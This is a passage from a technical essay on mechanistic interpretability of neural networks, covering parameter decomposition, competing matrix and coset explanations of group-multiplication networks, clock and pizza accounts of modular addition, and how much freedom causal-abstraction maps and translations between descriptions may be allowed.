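Another approach, *parameter decomposition*, splits the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights, instead of building a replacement. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version for toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

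They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where each part reads along one direction, V_c, and writes along one direction, U_c. A separate network estimates which parts matter for a given input. Training then requires that all the other parts can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, with little effect on the output. Some of the combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

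This requirement removes some of the freedom that autoencoders have. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies and counted only one as important for each input, the tests would sometimes leave the other copies on, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method up to eight times as many parts, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number used grew almost in proportion to the number available.

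In the main experiment, the method used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. With just the important parts switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition roughly withstood 20 steps of optimisation by the program searching for damaging removals, but after 160 steps the output bore no resemblance to the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't be robust to every such attack, but how robust it should be is a matter of judgement.

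The weights alone also don't determine how to divide them into parts. The step that adds h₁ and h₂ has weights (1, 1). We can treat it as one part that reads the sum, or as two parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that each read one activation. If both activations are usually present, one part gives the shorter description. If only one is ever present at a time, each of the two parts is needed half as often, and the method's penalty on frequent use favours the split. The division therefore depends on the data and the penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their penalty is the best.

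### Claims that carry over

Deleting a feature of an autoencoder means subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activations h, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. A researcher with a different autoencoder can make the same subtraction and will see the same output, even if none of their features points along dᵢ. So a claim about the effect of changing h by a stated vector doesn't depend on the decomposition. Neither does a claim about the effect of removing h's component in a stated plane, which is useful when different runs find the same plane but different axes.

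Translation between two autoencoders is less exact than translation between two sets of axes, because each autoencoder leaves a different part of h unexplained. One autoencoder's amounts z don't in general determine the other's. We need the activations themselves to translate between them, so a report that names a feature only by its label, such as "the Einstein feature", can't be translated.

The number of features and their relative importance depend on the decomposition. So do claims that something is absent, which matter more for safety. If an auditor finds no feature for an applicant's nationality, a larger autoencoder, or one trained from a different starting point, might still contain one. An auditor who relies on a single circuit has the same problem.

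The auditor could instead ask whether any weighted sum of the activations reveals the applicant's nationality. The answer is the same whichever axes we use, because rotating the axes turns every weighted sum into another weighted sum. In the example, h₁ + h₂ becomes √2 × u. Barez and colleagues suggest that when researchers already know which concept they are looking for, methods trained to detect it may be more reliable than searching a list of features. If no weighted sum reveals nationality, the network might still store it in another form, but the result wouldn't depend on which features an autoencoder happened to learn.

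## Rival accounts of networks that learned group multiplication

Rotating a layer's axes can make two accurate descriptions of it look unrelated, so researchers who publish conflicting accounts of the same kind of network may disagree only about axes. Small networks that learned to multiply in a group are a good case to check, because three teams studied the same setup and explained it differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with matrices. Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explained them with subsets of the group called cosets, and argued that the two accounts are not equivalent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined both accounts and asked how much accuracy they could prove from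 each.

### Adding hours and moving cards

A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members. The rule must be associative, one member must leave all the others unchanged when combined with them, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. Nine plus five is two, adding twelve leaves every hour unchanged, and adding nine undoes adding three. Mathematicians call such a group cyclic and write C_n for the one with n members, numbered from 0 to n − 1.

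The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards in five places. The product xy means applying y and then x. The order matters, unlike when adding hours on a clock.

The network receives x and y and has to name xy. For S₅ there are only 120² = 14,400 questions, so a researcher can check every answer. Each neuron looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and replaces a negative total with zero. It then raises or lowers the score of each possible answer z. Apart from a constant for each answer, the score is

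score(z) = Σ uᵢ(z) max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where the sum runs over the neurons. The network chooses the answer with the highest score. Each neuron therefore amounts to three functions on the group, l, r and u. To explain the network, we have to say what these functions are and why the score peaks at the right answer.

### One function, two lists of numbers

A function on C₆ is a list of six values. The discrete Fourier transform turns it into six coefficients, which measure how strongly the function oscillates at each frequency k:

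f̂(k) = Σ f(t) e^(−2πikt/6),

where t runs from 0 to 5. Another sum recovers the values:

f(t) = (1/6) Σ f̂(k) e^(2πikt/6).

| Function | Values at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Coefficients at k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 | 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 6 |
| B | 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 |
| C | 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 |

From the coefficients of B, for example, we get f(0) = (6 + 6 + 6)/6 = 3 and f(1) = 1 + 2 cos 120° = 0. The translation loses no information. It also applies to interventions, since adding 3 to the value at t = 1 is the same operation as adding 3e^(−2πik/6) to the kth coefficient, for every k. The translation therefore meets both of Weatherall's conditions, as the rotation of a layer's axes did.

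The two accounts would have been equivalent if one team had only listed the values of l, r and u and the other had only listed their Fourier coefficients. But each team also claimed that these functions have a special form. For a cyclic group, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that each function uses a single frequency, counting k and 6 − k as one because a real-valued wave needs both. Stander and colleagues claimed that each function is constant on cosets. A *subgroup* is a subset that is itself a group, such as {0, 3} in C₆, and its *cosets* are the sets we get by shifting it: {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

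Function A uses a single frequency but is not constant on the cosets of {0, 3} or {0, 2, 4}. Function B is constant on the cosets of {0, 3} but mixes two frequencies, 0 and 2. Only C has both properties. The Fourier transform can restate either claim in the other's vocabulary, but that doesn't make the two claims equivalent.

### Multiplying matrices

A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each member x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). On a clock, the matrix for t hours can be a rotation by 30t degrees. An *irreducible* representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones. For groups in general, these play the role of frequencies. S₅ has seven of them. The *sign* representation assigns 1 to a rearrangement made with an even number of swaps and −1 to one made with an odd number. The *standard* representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

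On Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network follows three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the right answer, z = xy, gets the highest score. On a clock, the trace is twice the cosine of the angle between xy and z. The right answer scores 2 and an answer three hours off scores 0.

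In Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network, the traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. They also deleted parts of the activations and measured the effect on the network's loss, which is near zero when the correct answer gets nearly all the probability and about 4.79 when all 120 answers get equal probability. Deleting the part that matched ρ(xy) in the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Deleting the parts that matched only ρ(x) or ρ(y) did not change the loss.

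### Tracking cards

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of rearrangements of five and six cards. They found that most neurons' functions were almost exactly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. To put one of their examples in terms of cards, suppose y moves the card in place 5 to place p, and x moves the card in place q to place 1. Then xy moves the card in place 5 to place 1 exactly when p = q.

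The neuron looks up l(x) = 6 − 2q, which is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and r(y) = 2p − 6. Their sum, 2(p − q), is zero exactly when the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. The 24 rearrangements x that share a value of q form a coset, as do the 24 rearrangements y that share a value of p. This neuron is active only when p is greater than q, and another with the signs reversed is active only when p is less than q. Together, the neurons for all 25 pairs of places determine where every card went.

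As a check, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that failed their criterion for concentrating on cosets. Accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

### Equal scores from different workings

On the coset account, an answer z scores well when it shares many cosets with xy. In the card example, the score is the number of cards that z and xy put in the same place. The trace of xyz⁻¹ in the standard representation is that number minus one. The right answer has a count of 5 and a trace of 4, while an answer that differs by one swap has a count of 3 and a trace of 2. Subtracting one from every score doesn't change which is highest, so for this representation the idealised versions of the two accounts choose the same answer to every question.

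They differ about how the network computes its answer. Stander and colleagues looked for the matrix multiplication in the hidden layer and found no evidence of it, except in the sign representation, where the network only multiplies 1s and −1s. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered ρ(xy) from the activations almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence for multiplication than it seems. The 25 facts about which card went where form a grid with a single 1 in each row and column, and a fixed linear formula turns this grid into ρ(xy), so a researcher could recover the matrix even from a network that had only tracked where each card went.

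Stander and colleagues also argued that the accounts can't be equivalent because subgroups don't pair up with irreducible representations. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. Neurons for one subgroup sometimes used different representations in different training runs, so under the matrix account they would be different circuits. This rules out a one-to-one dictionary between cosets and representations, but it doesn't show that either claim about the weights is false.

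Every S₅ network that Wu and colleagues examined fits both claims, as function C does. The card-tracking neuron also fits both. Its values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, so l lies entirely in the standard representation. If we added 1 to each value of l and subtracted 1 from each value of r, the neuron would behave identically and both functions would still be constant on cosets, but each would now mix in a second representation. The coset account doesn't explain why the network's functions each stay within one representation, and the matrix account doesn't explain why they are constant on cosets.

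### Interventions with the same result

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with interventions, and the results matched their expectations. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained on C₅₃. Since 53 is prime, C₅₃ has no subgroups except {0} and itself, so these networks can't be using the coset method.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on C₅₃ |
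|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| exchange the tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the signs in one table | 0% | 0% |
| reverse the signs in both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| use the total's size, ignoring its sign | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also lowered the loss in both groups. Stander and colleagues had called this a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. For any total s,

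max(0, s) = (s + |s|)/2,

and in their formula for the network the s/2 terms cancel when we add up the neurons. Replacing max(0, s) with |s| therefore roughly doubles the useful part of each activation, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it, because networks that work differently pass them too.

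### Proving that a network is right

Wu and colleagues' own account fills in what the other two leave open. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors in the way S₅ permutes cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and up to scaling its functions are

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,  r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′,

where a is a fourth-dimensional vector shared by all 25 neurons. In the card example, a stands for the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, and b and b′ select places 1 and 5.

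The formula for u explains how the network uses the neuron. Whenever the neuron is active, xy has not moved the card from place 5 to place 1, and the neuron lowers the score of every answer that does. The right answer therefore escapes this penalty from all 25 neurons. For a wrong answer, consider the five neurons that could penalise it, one for each card. Their totals add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer loses points. (This assumes that the five numbers in a are different.)

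To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and has weights as close as possible to the real ones.
2. It calculates the margin M by which the idealised network's right answer beats the next best.
3. It calculates a limit L on how much the differences in weights could reduce that margin.
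4. It counts a question as proved if M is greater than L.

The share of proved questions is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. This bound holds even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation makes L large or M small. Running the network on all 14,400 questions would give the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should shorten the calculation. On Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network has the same margin for every question, so the program needs to run it only once.

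They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every question. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because the program could guarantee nothing for roughly half the networks. Many of those networks did not fit the explanation, either because a varied from neuron to neuron or because some of the pairs b, b′ were missing. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

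This favours their account, but a guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false. The coset account leaves many of the weights unspecified, so the program has to use the worst case for them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much more informative because it depends on the real weights being close to the predicted ones, not just on the network's answers.

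The accounts also differ about which representations networks should learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected a representation's dimension to matter, but networks learned the standard representation far more often than another of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest set of vectors permuted by the other representation has ten members, compared with five for the standard one. A complete circuit for it therefore needs 10² = 100 neurons instead of 25. A six-dimensional representation would need 400, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned it.

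### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers had a similar disagreement about modular addition, which is multiplication in a cyclic group. In both accounts, the network places the two numbers on a circle. In the "clock" account it then adds their angles, while in the "pizza" account, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2023 for some networks, it takes the midpoint between the two points.

On a twelve-hour dial, a clock network that adds 1 and 3 computes the point for 4, on the rim. A pizza network computes the midpoint of 1 and 3, which lies towards 2, at 0.87 of the radius from the centre. For 1 and 7 the midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the answer, so the network has to use other frequencies. The two accounts predict different intermediate values.

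Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested this prediction on networks of both kinds, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer of both kinds, the values for a given frequency filled a disc, as the pizza account predicts, and the signal weakened as the two numbers moved apart. In a comparison based on 703 trained networks, the two kinds were nearly indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The clock account therefore described the first layer incorrectly and was not a translation of the pizza account.

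They did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side. These networks keep a separate point on the circle for each number, which takes four coordinates, and adding the two points gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both arrangements as members of one family. But the addition can't be undone, because 1 and 7 add to the centre of the disc, as do 2 and 8, so belonging to the same family in this sense is weaker than equivalence.

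*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, bases its abstract algorithm for both kinds of network on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so the paper introduces *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle once we rearrange it to suit a neuron's frequency. Each neuron narrows down the answer to such a set, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

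This template predicts that the number of frequencies should grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in networks of several designs. But the template rules out much less than the original coset account, because a single wave is positive on about half the circle, and even that half counts as an approximate coset. Like the common core of two dual theories, the template leaves out the details on which the accounts disagree, so two networks can both fit it and still have different activations.

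### From observation to theorem

By 2026, mathematicians had proved part of what the earlier teams observed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate, and that the neuron's weights take the form bᵀρ(x)a that Wu and colleagues had found, with matching vectors in the different layers. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that two-layer networks whose initial weights are very small learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the group's members are encoded.

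The theorem by He and colleagues applies to networks that square each neuron's total instead of replacing negative totals with zero, and that train on every question. It also doesn't require b to belong to a small set of vectors that the group permutes. The theorem therefore supports the claim that each neuron uses one representation, but it doesn't explain the cosets in S₅.

It doesn't settle how often Wu and colleagues' fuller account applies, either. They also tested networks trained on A₅, the group of 60 rearrangements of five cards that take an even number of swaps, and 78% of those networks didn't fit the account.

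*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to operations that do not form a group. Its summary of the original algorithm still includes the step in which the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence for that step in S₅ beyond the sign representation, and the theorem about single representations doesn't establish it.

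## How much freedom a translation may have

A translation can perform a computation that the network never does, as the fixed formula that turns card positions into the matrix ρ(xy) shows. Weatherall made a similar complaint about the dual reading Ẽ, which recovers the old predictions only by undoing the duality map. The same method would work for any reversible map. If we may choose a translation after seeing which predictions it must reproduce, we can always make the predictions match, so the match is no evidence that the two descriptions agree.

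Philosophers ran into this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. One early answer, which Geiger and colleagues associate with Hilary Putnam, requires only a mapping that matches each step of the program to a change in the object. By that standard, a cup of tea that cools from 80 to 70 to 60 degrees would count as running a program that reads 2 and 2, adds them and writes 4, since we can pair the three temperatures with the three steps. Such objections, known as triviality arguments, convinced many philosophers that the mapping needs further limits.

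Requiring a translation to preserve the effects of interventions still leaves much of the freedom, because we have to translate the interventions too. The requirement looks like a suitable limit because we can't use the pairing to predict what would happen if someone reheated the tea halfway through.

### Writing in the answer

In the network with idle neurons, let D₁ be what those neurons record, namely whether the first pair of objects matches, and let D₂ be the answer that other neurons compute. Swapping D₁ agreed with the three-step algorithm in only half of the cases. But Geiger and colleagues show that a reversible function turns D₁ and D₂ into the algorithm's two comparisons, B₁ and B₂:

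B₁ = D₁,  B₂ = [D₁ = D₂].

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. The function gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, as the algorithm requires. If we set B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ at 0, the algorithm's answer changes to 1, because the two results are now the same. To make this change in the network, we have to translate it back, setting D₁ to 0 and D₂ to [0 = 0] = 1. The network then answers 1, but only because we wrote 1 into the part that holds the answer.

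All 256 swaps of B₁ now succeed. The dictionary loses no information and preserves every prediction, so both of Weatherall's conditions hold. Changing x₁ in the network with rotated axes also meant changing two neurons, so changing two parts of the network at once is not a problem in itself. In that network, though, removing x₁ subtracts the same vector whatever the value of x₂. Here we have to work out [B₁ = B₂] before we know what to write into the network. That comparison is the algorithm's last step, which the researcher is now doing in place of the network.

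### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a trick of this kind is almost always available. The proof concerns an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. To swap a variable, a researcher applies φ to the activations from the base and the source, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, applies φ⁻¹ to the result and runs the rest of the network.

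The theorem covers any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. It establishes that some choice of φ makes every such swap produce the output that the algorithm predicts. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. The paper proves that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
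- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with XOR. Suppose an XOR network has a layer of two neurons whose joint activations are different for each of the four inputs. We want to show that this layer computes v = x₁ OR x₂, as in the first design, where the output is v AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂). We choose φ so that its first coordinate is v and its second encodes the whole input.

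| Record of the input | v | When this combination occurs | Output the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | ordinary run | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | ordinary run | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | ordinary run | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | ordinary run | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | only after a swap | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | only after a swap | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | only after a swap | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | only after a swap | 0 |

The first four combinations must correspond to the activations that the layer produces on ordinary runs. The last four never occur on those runs, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to them. If we choose unused activations for which the network happens to give the output in the last column, all 16 swaps succeed.

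The same recipe works for the second design, where v = x₁ AND NOT x₂, using the same two neurons. Both designs get a perfect score, even though they contradict each other about the network's inner states. The network only keeps the inputs distinct and can produce either output, and everything else comes from the map.

### Success with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Researchers usually look for one with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three types of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, linear maps rotate the axes, and non-linear maps are reversible neural networks.

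On the task with two pairs of objects, whether the separate comparisons still appear to be present in the last of three layers depends on the type of map. Interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in that layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps also gave more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

The experiments with language models used sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The algorithm then answers with the other name. Of the four Pythia models tested, only the larger two learn this task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. An untrained model can't complete the sentences, so its high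 score is evidence about the map, not about how the model works.

The search failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects into a variable, with accuracy staying near 50% for all three types of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, since the activations did seem to contain the object. A map's ability to make a network fit an algorithm therefore depends on its size as well as its type.

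### A direction that borrows its effect

Researchers had begun to argue about such searches two years earlier, when the maps were only linear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network that turns an input x into the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output through h₃. Changing h₁ doesn't affect the output, so they call it *disconnected*. They call h₂ *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't.

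If we run the network on 1 and copy in the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run on 5, leaving h₂ − h₁ and h₃ unchanged, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying only h₃ also gives 5. This makes the direction h₁ + h₂ appear to carry the input to the output, although neither neuron does so on ordinary runs. The sum differs between the two runs because of h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and copying it changes the output by activating h₂, which is normally dormant.

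Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, they searched for a direction that records the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, though patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. The same removal made much less difference for a direction in the residual stream. Patching that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the removal.

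Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search, apply the removal test to h₃, the direction in the toy network that both sides accept, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied the S₅ networks.) Only the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction seems to fail the test.

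That calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. In their experiments, Makelov and colleagues stretched such vectors back to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the loss larger, but in the toy network it restores the full effect and the output is 5. The diagonal direction also passes the test with stretching. Without stretching, the diagonal direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps 20%. Either way, the test can't be used to identify the misleading direction in this network.

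The toy network may not contain a misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that we can rotate its axes so that the diagonal takes the role of h₃ and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. The original and rotated axes give equivalent descriptions of the network, as they would for any layer.

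GPT-2 is a less clear case. Makelov and colleagues argue that a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream, so they assume that a network's components are natural units. Wu and colleagues reply that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This part of the dispute is about W, since the effect is large if W includes probabilities and almost absent if it includes only answers.

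*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that doesn't depend on a dormant direction. If a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman is added to a language model, with no connections to later layers, the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose this neuron is at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that another direction, which controls the verb, is at −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one.

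"The man" then gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), and the model continues both with "is". But if we copy the sum of the two numbers from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man", leaving their difference unchanged, we get (0, 2), and the verb becomes "are". Gender now appears to control whether the verb is plural. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They found such features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

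Sutter and colleagues require the two directions in a parasite feature to be causally independent, and acknowledge that causal independence is hard to define for a deep network. A genuine feature may also be spread over several directions, so without a test of independence we can't always tell it from a parasite feature.

### What each limit rules out

Requiring φ to be linear excludes both the table for XOR and the formula [D₁ = D₂]. This requirement assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store information in lines, planes and other flat subspaces of the activations. The strictest requirement allows only the identity map, and assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Evidence against the hypothesis is growing. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can find the plane that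 contains the circle, but it can't produce a single coordinate that counts the days.

The evidence for trusting linear maps is mixed. As a Pythia model learned to complete the sentences about two people, the maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and it gives no formal reason to prefer them. Parasite features show that linear maps can also mislead.

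Another approach is to permit non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with eight layers scored almost perfectly before that, whereas maps with one or two layers did so only later. A size limit would therefore have excluded some of the high scores from before the model began to master the task. Using one means assuming that networks store information in a form that is simple by our chosen measure, and nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read a concept off the activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe could be.

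An easy precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy just as well, its fit to the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Testing the map on new inputs excludes maps that only memorise. When the training and test sentences about two people had no names in common, the non-linear maps scored poorly. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A map that always returns the source's answer would pass such a test.

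This limit assumes that the network represents new inputs the same way as familiar ones. How much it excludes also depends on how new the inputs are, since the maps for untrained networks succeeded on unseen examples of the kind the maps were trained on. It probably won't exclude every parasite feature, because the added neuron would have the same effect for any subject whose gender it recorded, including subjects the researcher never used in the search.

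The last proposal is to account for everything the description leaves out. The theorem depends on leftover coordinates, such as the record of the input in the XOR example. If researchers had to report what those coordinates contain and how they affect the output, the report would show that the record and v together determine the answer. They would also have to report that the gender neuron has no effect by itself. Agreement under interventions doesn't provide this information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under corresponding interventions even when we don't know where the network represents each variable.

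This proposal assumes the least of the four about how networks store information, because it applies to any kind of map. But it assumes that someone can describe the leftovers, which may be most of the activations in a large model. Having a part with no effect is also not enough reason to reject a direction, because, as Wu and colleagues observe, inputs normally cause some variation that has no effect on later layers.

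### Relabelling and nothing else

It is possible to be much stricter. Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, use the same branch of mathematics as Weatherall to say when two causal diagrams describe the same system. In their approach, a causal model is a functor. It assigns a set of possible values to each variable in the diagram, and a table of probabilities to each link from causes to an effect. A translation α converts the values of each variable separately, and for every link from X to Y it must satisfy

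α_Y ∘ f = f′ ∘ α_X,

where f is the table in the first model and f′ is the table in the second. Following the link and then translating the effect has to give the same result as translating the cause and then following the corresponding link. Otsuka and Saigo prove that interventions on two models related in this way also have consistent results.

Such a translation may discard detail. Otsuka and Saigo give the example of translating a diagram in which diet affects heart disease through two kinds of cholesterol into one with only total cholesterol. Two models are equivalent only if the translation between them is reversible. A translation can involve chance, for instance by turning one value into "high" nine times in ten and "low" otherwise, but undoing that would require negative probabilities. The only reversible translations are therefore those that rename the values one for one. They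 conclude that two models are equivalent exactly when the variables of one are the relabelled variables of the other.

This standard allows the exchange of AND with OR, since that only renames true and false. It rules out the function that turns D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂, because B₂ depends on two variables. It would also rule out rotating a layer's axes, even though that translation is harmless, because each new coordinate depends on several old ones. Otsuka and Saigo consider only variables with finitely many values, so their theorem doesn't cover rotations directly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many other definitions of causal abstraction fit the same mathematical pattern but differ in which interventions they include.

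Beckers (2020) proposes a more permissive standard in *Equivalent Causal Models*. Two models are equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information about the variables they share. The two XOR designs share only their inputs and output, so they would presumably count as equivalent without any translation between their inner states. This standard suits someone who cares only about outputs, but not the developer who plans to delete a neuron.

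### Comparing implementations

Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. They measure how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other, and the larger this distance is, the less equivalent the interpretations are. This lets them compare two descriptions without building a dictionary between them.

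Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate the answer from variants of each network, with a score called *congruity*. Two networks count as close if a linear map can turn the activations of either into those of the other with little error. In each of n rounds, the procedure checks both networks in turn, and adds 1 to a running total s whenever a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. The score is

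congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks are indistinguishable, each check is a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Each of the six hand-written algorithms had 100 variants with different architectures and weights. The average of 0.43 among the sorting algorithms means that a network was closer to a variant of its own algorithm in nearly four out of five checks. The 0.01 between sorting and counting means that this happened in almost every check.

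Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about two people. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with the earlier findings, but models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could explain why their activations are alike. The hand-written algorithms are better evidence because their variants differed in architecture. Two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva offer only a tentative explanation.

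Under the definition, whether a network implements an interpretation still depends on which mappings we allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if we allow all of them, almost any network implements any interpretation, by the theorem about arbitrary algorithms. Their score allows only linear translation between activations, so two networks that run the same algorithm could get a low score if they store its variables in different non-linear forms.

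The method also works on only one task at a time. It can't settle a dispute about two descriptions of one network, because comparing a network with itself would give a high score however it was described. It might be possible to adapt the method by making a separate set of variants for each description, changing only the parts that are irrelevant according to that description. If only one set kept the network's behaviour on the task, the descriptions would differ on which parts matter.
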